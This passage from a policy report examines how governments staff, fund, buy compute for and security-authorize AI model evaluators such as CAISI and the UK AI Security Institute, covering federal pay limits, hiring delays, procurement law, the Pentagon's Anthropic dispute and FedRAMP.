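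Federal departments describe the same problem for cybersecurity staff, whose skills overlap with those an evaluator needs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined five departments, including Commerce, in *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025). All five said that the gap between federal and private pay made it harder to recruit or keep people. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that their salaries were uncompetitive in some areas, even with special incentives and benefits.

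The departments had tried many remedies, including student loan repayments, cash awards, temporary promotions and special pay rates, but no department had evaluated whether they worked. Treasury officials also reported the pay gap, but said their recruitment shortfall and retention rate didn't justify a plan to close it. So the audit shows that officials widely regard pay as a problem, but not how many vacancies better pay would fill.

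### How long federal hiring takes

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*. The target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 60% in 101 days and by almost half in 80 days, so an evaluator that starts recruiting when a new danger appears will get its staff late.

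Some of the hiring time goes into steps that protect fair competition. Agencies must announce vacancies publicly and check candidates' eligibility, although they have some discretion beyond these rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. Under the Trump administration's 2025 reforms, agencies are supposed to test applicants' skills instead of asking them to rate themselves. The *Merit Hiring Fact Sheet* (2025) also calls for faster background checks and for agencies to share lists of qualified candidates, so that one agency can hire someone another has already assessed.

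The 101-day average needs some caution because agencies don't all start counting at the same point. FEDagent's *DHS Needs Better Processes to Hire Priority Staff* describes a GAO finding that some parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) counted from the first job posting and others from when applications arrived. OPM accepted both methods. The second leaves out any time a vacancy spent waiting for applicants, so two offices could report different figures for hiring that took equally long. By January 2026, DHS had updated its requirements for compiling the data, and GAO considered the update consistent with its recommendation.

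GAO has had the same trouble with its own figures. Newhouse (2026), in *The watchdog gets watched*, reported that GAO's inspector general found the agency had left some data out of its fiscal 2024 calculations and had been inconsistent about when hiring began.

An average hiring time also doesn't show how long it takes to fill the jobs that matter most to an evaluator. Technical specialists may have to pass several interviews and a practical test, and many need a security clearance. AISI's process isn't especially short either. Its program manager candidates have a screening interview, a take-home exercise and three more interviews. But AISI reviews applications as they arrive, which helps it reach good candidates before they accept another offer.

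### Higher pay without fast hiring

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run a useful American experiment with special pay for technical staff. In 2014, Congress let DHS design its own personnel system for cybersecurity specialists, with salaries that could go well above the General Schedule ceiling. The department replaced job-by-job applications with general assessments of skill and aptitude. It took seven years to build the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which it launched in November 2021.

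By May 2022, one person had started work under DHS's new cyber talent system (Government Executive, *After 7 Years, DHS's New Cyber Talent System Boasts Just One Hire*, 2022). By August there were about four, against a goal of 150 job offers by the end of September (Nextgov, *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent*, 2022). The head of CISA told Congress that the total had reached about 80 by April 2023 (Nextgov, *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires*, 2023).

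*Finding 500,000* (Hysen, 2024), testimony to Congress by the department's chief information officer, gives the fullest figures. By May 2024, DHS had received nearly 25,000 applications, made just over 345 initial offers and brought in 189 people, but it still had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies. It had added about eight people a month in the 13 months after April 2023. At that rate, filling those vacancies through the special system alone would take around 20 years.

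DHS had received 25,000 applications and had a pool of more than 1,000 people who had already passed its assessments, over five times as many as it had hired, so a lack of interest doesn't explain how few people it hired. Some of its vacancies may have been in offices that didn't yet use the system, or may have needed skills that the people in the pool lacked. Hysen said that security vetting sometimes determined how fast people could start, and admitted that the department had taken too long to launch the system.

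Hysen also reported that 94% of the system's employees stayed for two years, compared with 80% in the technology industry. This is weak evidence that better pay keeps people. Only a handful of the 189 employees had joined two years before he testified, too few for a 94% rate to mean much or even be possible. The figure more likely counts everyone still employed, including people hired a few months earlier. Hysen said the department needed more data over time.

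DHS started faster with its AI Corps, a team of AI specialists it announced in February 2024. By June, more than 6,000 people had applied for the 50 places, seven had started and another 19 were in the process of joining. Hysen said the department pitched the jobs as a chance for technology experts "to make a real difference for our nation."

Financial regulators are the other important exception to the General Schedule. Congress let several banking regulators set their own pay in 1989 and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission similar freedom in 2002. These agencies compete for staff with banks and law firms, much as CAISI competes with AI companies. Unlike CAISI, the banking regulators cover their costs mainly by charging the industry they supervise, rather than through yearly appropriations. Congress could quite easily copy their pay rules for CAISI, but copying their funding would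 require charging AI developers and adding new safeguards for the center's independence.

### Digital service teams and their closure

The federal government has also recruited technologists without paying much above the ordinary scale. The US Digital Service, which the White House set up in 2014, sent small teams to repair agencies' failing technology projects. 18F, which began the same year in the General Services Administration, built software for other agencies, which paid for its work. Both offered fixed terms instead of a career, with roughly the usual civil service pay ceiling.

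Hysen, a founder of the Digital Service, said it had recruited hundreds of people for such "tours of duty." He credited outreach, flexible pay and hiring rules, faster onboarding and a culture that appealed to technologists. He was not a neutral judge, but the number of recruits supports his main point that engineers will leave Silicon Valley for a few years if the work matters and the hiring process is tolerable.

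The government then gave up much of this capacity within weeks. In January 2025, President Trump turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, the base for his campaign to cut government spending. More than 20 of its staff resigned the following month. The General Services Administration closed 18F at the start of March. People who had accepted lower pay to work on a public mission learned that a new administration could quickly end or redefine that mission.

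The administration has since begun recruiting technologists again. In December 2025, OPM launched Tech Force, which brings early-career engineers into agencies for two years. By mid-November 2026, the program had about 500 engineers, roughly half its initial goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is about 45 a month, compared with six a month under the DHS system from its launch to May 2024. Federal hiring can evidently move faster when the personnel agency makes it a priority, although a two-year program for early-career engineers is easier to fill than a team of specialists in biological weapons or agent scaffolds.

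Two years is also a short time for an evaluator, because a new engineer has to learn the test software and how to read agents' transcripts, and leaves soon after becoming useful. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reported that OPM was considering versions of the program for particular departments, which might help with specialization but not turnover. Newhouse (2026), in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, described a House bill that would make it easier for such fellows to move into longer-term federal work.

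### What pay doesn't explain

CAISI may find it harder to hire than AISI at similar salaries, partly because fewer people are eligible. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, though its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. Most permanent jobs in the American civil service are open only to citizens and nationals. Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, so this rule excludes some of the people who know frontier models best, whatever the salary.

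Researchers' shares in AI companies make hiring harder in a way that higher salaries can't easily fix. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances, apart from small holdings. A researcher who left an AI company to test its models would usually have to sell any shares in it, and might lose those that hadn't vested. Employees can often defer the capital gains tax on a required sale, but shares in a private company may be impossible to sell on demand. An early employee's shares in a leading developer may be worth many years of federal pay, so another $30,000 in salary would make little difference. A government evaluator can't simply waive the rule, because its findings would lose credibility if its testers owned part of the company they were testing.

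Location affects staff at all levels. The largest American AI companies are around San Francisco, and a federal job may require a move across the country. GAO reported that Commerce had lost cybersecurity staff to other careers and to jobs closer to home. AISI is in London, where several leading developers have offices. It says some staff can work from government offices in other cities, such as Edinburgh and Bristol.

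Job security used to be one of the main things the American government could offer in place of higher pay. In 2025, about 317,000 federal employees left and about 68,000 joined, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. Many of those who lost their jobs early that year were recent hires still on probation, who have the weakest protection. A new evaluator is especially exposed to such cuts because its staff are largely recent hires.

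The cuts have also made recruiting harder. In November 2026, as young people's interest in government jobs declined, OPM's director and the transportation secretary visited a Texas university to encourage students to consider federal careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM's federal hiring push runs up against young workers' waning interest*). A higher salary could compensate for some of the risk of losing the job, but so could a credible promise that the job will still exist in three years, and that promise would cost less.

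Pay may still matter, because application figures cover only people who were willing to apply. They leave out any senior researchers who were deterred by the $197,200 limit. Pay probably matters least for junior engineers, who can gain unusual experience in a government evaluator, and most for the few people who can lead a research team. CAISSI would also need those few people to judge whether its junior engineers had tested a model hard enough.

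### Who joined and who left

Such people sometimes join AISI anyway. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming its research director and later its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he joined partly because coordination on AI was important and received too few resources. In April 2024, CAISI, then under its original name, also appointed a former OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, as its head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop the method that companies use to train models on human feedback.

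Irving had left by the autumn of 2026. In his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he said that he was moving back to the San Francisco area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit research organization. He didn't mention pay as a reason, called AISI his "favourite job to date" and praised its access to senior officials. He also thought that bureaucratic friction had decreased as AISI's results earned it more freedom. The essay was also a recruitment pitch, and people rarely complain about money in public when they leave a job they liked. But he left to start a nonprofit, so it is unlikely that a company salary drew him away.

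Other senior people have left AISI. Its careers page now lists Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as its former research director. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced AISI's director, Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. These departures are not very surprising, since people who come from companies or universities often stay two or three years. AISI's size suggests that it has replaced most of the people it has lost. In November 2026 its careers page listed no open technical research or engineering roles, which could mean that it had filled them or paused hiring.

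CAISI has lost staff more quickly and at more senior levels. The administration removed one director within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director would run the center for the time being. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) that the administration planned to move three more senior officials out of CAISI. ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader by November. No published account attributes these changes to pay, and raising the salary limit would not have prevented the April dismissal or the planned transfers.

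## Procurement: how governments buy compute, model use and expertise

An evaluator that can't hire enough specialists can pay outsiders to do some of the work, and it has to buy tokens and computing in any case. These purchases must follow rules that legislators wrote to prevent favoritism and overspending, without considering model release dates. The purchasing process can easily take up a 30-day testing window if officials start only when a model arrives. A single test costs little enough to qualify for much quicker procedures, but an evaluator that uses them mostly gets the same product as any other customer.

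### An ordinary purchase in the United States

Suppose CAISSI wants $2 million worth of tokens and cloud computing. Its engineers first write down their requirements, including the models, number of tokens and rate limits they need. A contracting officer, the only official who can commit the government to a contract, finds out which companies could meet them. A budget official then confirms that the money is available and that Congress granted it for this kind of purpose.

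The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 then generally requires the agency to let every qualified company make an offer. The agency publishes a solicitation and compares the offers against criteria it announced in advance. It can skip this step if the need is urgent or only one company can meet it. Several cloud companies sell access to Anthropic's Claude, so a contracting officer who wants to buy access only from Anthropic for a test may have to explain why the other sellers are unsuitable.

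Most awards draw no protest, but a losing company can file one with GAO, which audits agencies and also rules on contract disputes. If the company files within a few days, the law normally suspends the contract until GAO decides, although the agency can override the suspension for urgent work.

The best public data on timing come from the Pentagon, where GAO measured the time from a request for offers to the contract award. The table compares GAO's figures with the limit on early access in the June executive order. It also includes an archived federal schedule of maximum processing times, which run from the day the purchasing office receives a request.

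| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Government access before a covered model goes to other partners | Up to 30 |
| Request for offers to award, $250,000 to $50 million (Pentagon median, 2022) | 29 |
| Request for offers to award, $50 million or more (Pentagon median, 2022) | 255 |
| Order on an existing contract, from receipt of the request (archived schedule) | Up to 60 |
| New contract of $500,000 to $5 million, from receipt of the request (archived schedule) | Up to 210 |
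| GAO decision on a protest | Up to 100 |

A purchase at the 29-day median would leave one day for testing, and half of such purchases take longer. The median excludes the weeks or months officials spend on the requirement and the funds check. A protest could delay the tokens until three months after the model's release.

These figures are only a rough guide to CAISI's purchases. Commerce may be slower or faster than the Pentagon, where, according to GAO, the median time for smaller contracts fell from 36 days in 2019 while the median for the largest rose from 185 days. Official purchasing data also have gaps. *GAO Says Agencies' Procurement Data Reports Are Lacking* (Lyskawa, 2025) reported that most agencies that submitted data in 2023 had problems with their data quality reports. But no plausible error in the figures would make it safe to start buying on the day a model arrives, so the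 contract has to be in place before then.

### Paying by the token

Even with a contract in place, metered use is hard to budget for under federal spending law. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending or committing more than Congress has provided. Agencies must report violations to Congress and the president, and a deliberate violation is a crime. Budget officials therefore want to know the price before approving a purchase, but evaluators often can't tell them until they have run the test.

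The 780 attempts in the earlier worked example would cost $7,800 at AISI's average for cyber tasks and $46,800 at its upper bound. If CAISI committed $10,000 and the model needed long runs, the money would run out partway through. This wouldn't automatically break the law, because the center might have more money in the same account, but a contracting officer would have to add it before work continued.

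Agencies usually prevent overruns with a spending cap that cuts off the service. In a model test, the cap also limits how many tokens the model can use, so the evaluator may report the effect of the cap as a limit on the model's ability. Committing the full $46,800 avoids this problem but ties up six times the expected cost until the test ends. CAISSI can't do that for every test on a total budget of $10 million a year.

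Prepaid credits, which AI companies sell to ordinary customers, are a poor solution because federal law generally forbids agencies to pay for services before receiving them. There are limited exceptions for commercial products. An indefinite-quantity contract works better. It sets the price per token and a cap on total purchases, and the agency places an order for each test. The evaluator still has to estimate the size of each order, but adding to an order is much easier than writing a new contract.

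Annual budgets cause less trouble for NIST than for many agencies, because Congress has usually let it keep the money in its main research account until it is spent. Money granted for one year can normally pay only for that year's needs, which pushes agencies to spend quickly each September. CAISI is more constrained in the autumn, when agencies under a continuing resolution generally can't start new projects. If a developer unexpectedly offers a model in November, CAISI may have some money but no authority to begin a new kind of testing.

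The Technology Modernization Fund gave the center some financial relief, with conditions. In July 2024, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced $10 million for the Commerce Department to support what is now CAISI, in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). IFP calls the money a loan, but Representative Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The fund's law provides for repayment, but since 2021 its managers have let some agencies repay only part of what they receive, so the money may be part loan and part grant.

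If CAISI had to repay the full amount over five years, it would owe $2 million a year, a fifth of its appropriation. Such loans make sense for an agency replacing an old computer system, because the new one may save enough to cover the repayments. A test that finds a dangerous ability may be worth far more to the country, but it doesn't reduce NIST's expenses. The money was also set aside for test tools, best practices and research on models and safeguards. Stevens and Representative Jay Obernolte had asked Congress for another $10 million in regular funding but didn't get it.

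### Faster routes and their limits

Small purchases are the simplest way to avoid a long competition. Since October 2025, a federal employee with a government purchase card has been able to spend up to $15,000 on most items without seeking competing offers. At AISI's average cost, $15,000 would cover all 780 cyber attempts. Testing one model in four areas would cost $145,000, which is below the $350,000 limit for simplified procedures. Adding thorough elicitation would raise the cost to $870,000, but agencies can also use simplified procedures for most commercial products up to $9 million. An evaluator can't split a large purchase into small ones to stay under a limit, so a planned $17 million yearly program would need a larger contract.

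On these numbers, price rarely forces an evaluator into a slow purchase. The terms of sale may cause more trouble. Developers' standard terms restrict hacking, which a cyber test has to attempt. They may also require the customer to cover the company's legal losses, an open-ended promise that the Antideficiency Act generally forbids agencies to make. Federal contract clauses cancel such promises, but the agency still has to negotiate permission for the hacking.

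GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products whose terms GSA has already negotiated, removes some of that work. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the catalog. GSA also negotiated government-wide "OneGov" deals, and GSA (2025) announced that Anthropic would charge each agency $1 for up to a year of Claude. Agencies can place orders under such arrangements without a full competition if the product has the necessary cloud security approval.

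These deals were designed for civil servants who want help with their work. A chat subscription is little use to an evaluator that needs billions of tokens, high rate limits and a model that does not refuse requests. The low prices are also temporary, so an agency that builds its work around a $1 service may have to pay the normal price a year later. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that AI companies had offered cheap access in the hope that agencies would widely adopt their products.

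Research agreements are better suited to special access. In August 2024, NIST's AI center signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, covering safety research, testing and evaluation. Under one common form, the cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory can exchange staff, equipment and services with a company and accept its money, but can't pay it. No losing bidder can protest, because the government isn't buying anything. A developer can decline, though, whereas a supplier with a signed contract has to deliver. A well-prepared evaluator would use a research agreement to get an unusual version of a model and a separate contract to pay for large amounts of computing.

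Some agencies can also use other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most of the usual purchasing rules. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was one. Mahmood (2026) says that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements the default for military AI purchases, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a proposal from the America First Policy Institute. Congress has extended the authority to use them to a few civilian agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, but many still lack it. Mahmood wants Congress to extend it across the government. That would help an evaluator buy a new kind of test environment, because agencies mainly use these agreements for research and prototypes. Buying tokens every month is more routine, and the small-purchase rules already cover much of it.

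Agencies can also buy work from each other under the Economy Act, and IFP suggests that other agencies could use it to pay CAISI for evaluations. This would bring in money without a new appropriation, but IFP regards it as a stopgap. An evaluator that depends on such orders would test what its customers wanted tested, and might have no funding to test a model that no agency planned to use.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, to remove most requirements that don't come from a statute. Officials issued shorter versions part by part over the following months, and agencies began using them before formal rulemaking was complete. The rewrite should reduce paperwork before an agency asks for offers, but it can't repeal the laws on competition, bid protests or overspending. Its larger effect is to leave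 more decisions to contracting officers, which helps an evaluator only if its contracting officer understands what the evaluator is trying to buy.

### Free access and company money

A developer could solve most of these problems by giving the evaluator free tokens, but American law restricts such gifts because they let an agency do more than Congress has paid for. An agency needs permission from Congress to accept them, and the Commerce Department has that permission for gifts of property that help its work. Free labor is harder to accept because the Antideficiency Act bans voluntary services except in emergencies that threaten life or property. The ban is mainly meant to stop people from working unasked and later demanding payment. GAO has long allowed unpaid work if the person agrees in writing beforehand never to seek payment.

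With the right agreement, a developer could probably lend CAISI an engineer or supply tokens at no charge. The legal rules address whether the government might receive an unexpected bill or get around Congress, but not whether the evaluator can still write an unfavorable report.

Companies can provide a large share of a government lab's resources. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of government money for Britain's new lab and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that these commitments are resources and services, not cash.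 The lab can't use them to pay a biologist or test a competitor's model. They also probably cost the companies less than their stated value, since credits valued at list price include the seller's margin.

At October's exchange rate, £100 million is about $134 million, enough to pay the $17 million token bill in the earlier example for nearly eight years. But the lab will be an independent non-profit, not a government evaluator, and its first projects are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. Company credits create little conflict of interest when scientists use a model to design a vaccine. The conflict would be serious if ministers later asked the lab whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's newest model helped people make biological weapons. The lab would have the right specialists to answer, but up to two-thirds of its announced backing would come from the companies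 whose models it was judging.

AISI has a closer connection to company money. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic all support its Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project funds outside research on making models behave as intended and doesn't pay for AISI's tests. Governments, charities and other funders also support the project, so no single company could easily close it. Still, AISI tests models from some of the same companies, and a dispute over a test could affect a research program that AISI's staff care about.

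There is a reasonable case for making developers pay, since they profit from the models and taxpayers shouldn't have to buy millions of dollars' worth of tokens from a company to find out whether its product is dangerous. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and banks help fund their regulators. Unlike voluntary support, these fees are set by law, so a company can't withhold them because it dislikes a finding. A government could similarly require every developer above a certain size to supply a fixed allowance of tokens, with no say in how evaluators use it. Until it does, an evaluator is safer if it can afford to finish its most important tests at full price.

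### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An evaluator can also lose a supplier over a dispute unrelated to testing. Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

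The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company from its purchasing schedule and from USAi.gov, its AI platform for agencies, and ended the $1 deal. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* lists national laboratories among the organizations that had tried or adopted Claude under that deal. Such laboratories have much of the government's expertise in nuclear and other weapons, so the order affected experts evaluators may need as well as office staff.

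On March 3, Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) compared Hegseth's public statement to the ban on Huawei equipment, which restricts what contractors use as well as what agencies buy.

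A federal court in California suspended Trump's order on March 26, and GSA restored Anthropic's products. The government-wide ban had lasted 27 days, almost as long as the longest testing window under the June executive order.

In April, several agencies were still asking whether they could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the White House budget office replied that it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 19 that the NSA was already using the model, even though the agency belongs to the department that had imposed the designation. Two days later, Axios reported that CISA, a civilian agency that defends American networks, had no access, while CAISI was reportedly testing the model.

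The designation therefore can't fully explain which agencies had Mythos. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get access. By July, CISA was using the model to check government code, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Three months is a long wait for an agency that protects critical infrastructure, because the model can find and exploit software flaws.

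The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the New York Times, reported that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles personally approved an exception that let the NSA keep its supply. Intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. An agency with less influence or a less urgent need couldn't count on the same exception.

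The courts have since ruled differently on two designations that the Pentagon made under separate laws. On August 27, the California judge struck down one of them (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, but it could not order other agencies and contractors to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably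 agree to do so.

CAISSI and CISA can use Claude under these rulings. The NSA's position is more awkward because the June order gives it a central role in testing frontier models, while its parent department excludes one of the leading developers. The appeals court was concerned with Claude's integration into the Pentagon's information systems, which is different from running a model on a sealed test network. But an official approving such a test would need to be willing to defend that distinction.

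### British direct awards and the European tender

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, also makes competition the normal method but allows a direct award where only one supplier will do. AISI used this exception for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It needed an organization that could find, employ and pay the report's specialist writers. On April 23, 2025, AISI's parent department, DSIT, published *International Resource* (2025), a notice that it planned to award the work directly. On May 19, DSIT announced a £720,000 award to Mila, a Canadian research institute, with a waiting period for objections until May 29.

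The published steps took 36 days, somewhat longer than the American testing window, even though AISI already knew whom it wanted. AISI got a team of experts this way without having to hire each one through the civil service. The government has also used direct awards for larger projects. Find a Tender, the official site for contract notices, lists a four-year, £10.5 million award to the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, for a Centre for AI Measurement. The stated reason for the direct award was a lack of competition on technical grounds.

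Some research contracts fall outside the act. Stotles' *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* records a government program that used the exemption for research and development services to award up to eight contracts. An evaluator could make a good case for using this exemption to commission new testing methods, but a much weaker one for using it to buy standard cloud computing.

A lawful purchase may still need internal approval. British departments must follow Treasury limits and central controls on spending, including on technology and consultants. Under rules announced in November 2024, a minister must approve consultancy contracts worth more than £600,000 or lasting longer than nine months. These controls make sense for a department that might otherwise hire management consultants for ordinary work, but they are less suited to an evaluator that needs two virologists for a month, if officials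 class the virologists as consultants. AISI avoids some purchases because it has priority access to public supercomputers.

The European Commission used an open tender to buy much of its outside technical help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the tender at €9.08 million. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. Contractors for these lots build private tests for the AI Office, help it model how harm could occur, and carry out red-teaming or uplift studies on request. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

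So the Commission is buying the scaffold and private tasks that AISI largely builds for itself. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* values the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear lot at €1.8 million, only enough for about six people for a year at IFP's cost per employee. The article encouraged AI safety organizations to bid because its author thought they were missing such opportunities. If the best testers don't know how to bid, or can't spare the staff to write a proposal, an open competition may favor companies that specialize in government work.

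The tender was open by mid-July 2025, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gave August 25 as the deadline for bids. By February 6, 2026, nearly seven months after the call, the consultancy Technopolis Group had announced its contract for the lot on wider social effects in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, although the parties may have signed earlier. That was fast enough to build tests before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026. It would have been far too slow for testing a particular model, which is presumably why the contracts include services on demand.

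### What went wrong with HealthCare.gov

Governments had trouble buying technology long before they needed to test AI models. The best-known American example is HealthCare.gov, the website for buying health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Only six people managed to enroll on October 1, 2013, the day it opened.

Purchasing rules played some part in this. The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, chose the main contractor, CGI Federal, from a small group of companies that already held a broad 2007 contract. This saved time but excluded companies outside the group. An evaluator would use much the same shortcut today to order tokens quickly, but avoiding a full competition doesn't guarantee a good result.

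Most of the failure came from how officials managed the work. GAO's 2014 audit found that the agency had begun without adequate planning, kept changing its requirements and supervised the contractor inconsistently. The value of the main contract grew from $56 million to more than $209 million. The health department's inspector general later found that nobody had been clearly in charge. No purchasing rule required officials to open the site before testing it properly from end to end.

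The repair supports this reading. A small group of engineers, some from Silicon Valley companies, joined the contractors and worked through the faults. More than five million people chose a plan through the federal site in its first enrollment season. In January 2014, the agency replaced CGI with Accenture, using the exception for urgent needs instead of holding a full competition. The law hadn't changed since October, but the government had gained people who could tell what was broken, and senior officials had a strong reason to use the flexibility they already had.

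Later audits support the same conclusion, though the rules are still partly to blame. GAO put federal technology buying on its list of high-risk programs in 2015, citing poor planning, unclear requirements and weak oversight. In *Federal Contracting* (2021), GAO urged agencies' procurement leaders to learn from successful companies, including by judging purchases on their results as well as on whether staff followed the process. The Pentagon's "color of money" rules are a better example of a legal obstacle. They separate funds for research, procurement and maintenance, although software developers do all three at once. According to Mahmood, this has delayed AI and software purchases for months and stopped some completely. Even a skilled contracting officer can't spend money from the wrong category, so Congress had to create a pilot program that combined the categories.

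Lack of expertise harms government evaluators most when officials write the contract requirements. A contracting officer could run a competition for "an AI cyber evaluation" correctly and still buy an automated benchmark with a token limit too low to produce useful results. To prevent this, someone in government has to know to ask for long runs, full transcripts and the right to raise the budget partway through.

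## Security authorization: approved systems, cleared people and classified computing

After signing a contract for a new service, a US government evaluator can't switch it on until an official accepts the security risk of the computer system that will use it. If the test involves classified information, the people running it also need security clearances, and they must work in a building and on a network approved for that level of classification. Different officials grant these approvals, though people often call them all "clearance," and many tests need only the approval for the system.

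| Test | System | People | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hacking tasks on a sealed-off network | Authorization for the test network | Usually no clearance | Ordinary office |
| Questions about nuclear weapons design | Separate authorization for classified work | Clearance for nuclear secrets | Accredited facility |
| Analysis of a closed model's weights | Authorization, plus the developer's own terms | Depends on the agreement | Very secure, but not always classified |

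### Approving a system

An authority to operate (ATO) is a senior official's written acceptance of the risk of running a particular computer system. NIST wrote the procedure that civilian agencies follow. The system's owner rates the harm a breach would do as low, moderate or high. That rating determines a list of security controls, such as two-factor login and records of who opened what. Engineers put the controls in place, an assessor checks them, and the official reviews the remaining weaknesses and decides whether to accept them. The agency then has to keep monitoring the system, and the official may have to decide again after a large change.

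This procedure suits AI evaluators poorly. Many of the controls are meant to keep attack tools off government networks, but a hacking test deliberately gives such tools to an agent with weakened safeguards. The sensible solution is a separate test network whose ATO covers a changing set of models and tasks, so that testing a new model counts as routine use. Getting a new ATO for each test would be too slow. In 2018, 18F, the government software team that the Trump administration later closed, described cutting the time its ATOs took from about six months to 30 days. Even at 30 days, authorization would use up the entire 30-day window in the June executive order.

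The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies share the inspection of a cloud service that dozens of them might otherwise inspect separately. On its older route, Rev5, a company finds an agency to sponsor it, documents its controls (323 for a moderate-risk service) and pays an independent assessor to test them. The sponsor grants an ATO, and FedRAMP reviews the package and lists the service in its marketplace. With few exceptions, the ATO must be active before FedRAMP starts its review, according to FedRAMP's *What milestone must be reached by June 2027*. Other agencies then reuse the package, but under the program's new rules, previewed in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), each must still complete its own authorization before using the service.

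FedRAMP authorization used to take years. In its review of fiscal 2025, FedRAMP (2025) said it had begun the year "in crisis." Final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes almost two, and a new company could expect the whole process to take two to three years, if it found a sponsor. FedRAMP had authorized only just over 350 services in 13 years. Nearly 90 more were waiting, and the program had planned to finish 50 that year.

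By September 2025, FedRAMP had cleared the backlog and cut its final review to under 30 days. GSA (2025), which runs the program, announced in August that authorization times had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. But a July progress report from FedRAMP (2025) gives five weeks as the typical length of its own review, which excludes the time a company spends finding a sponsor, writing the documents and paying for the assessment.

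Some of the gain also came from checking less. FedRAMP's board let reviewers focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk." That is defensible because an agency official has to sign off on the risk anyway, but it leaves more of the judgment to agencies' own security staff.

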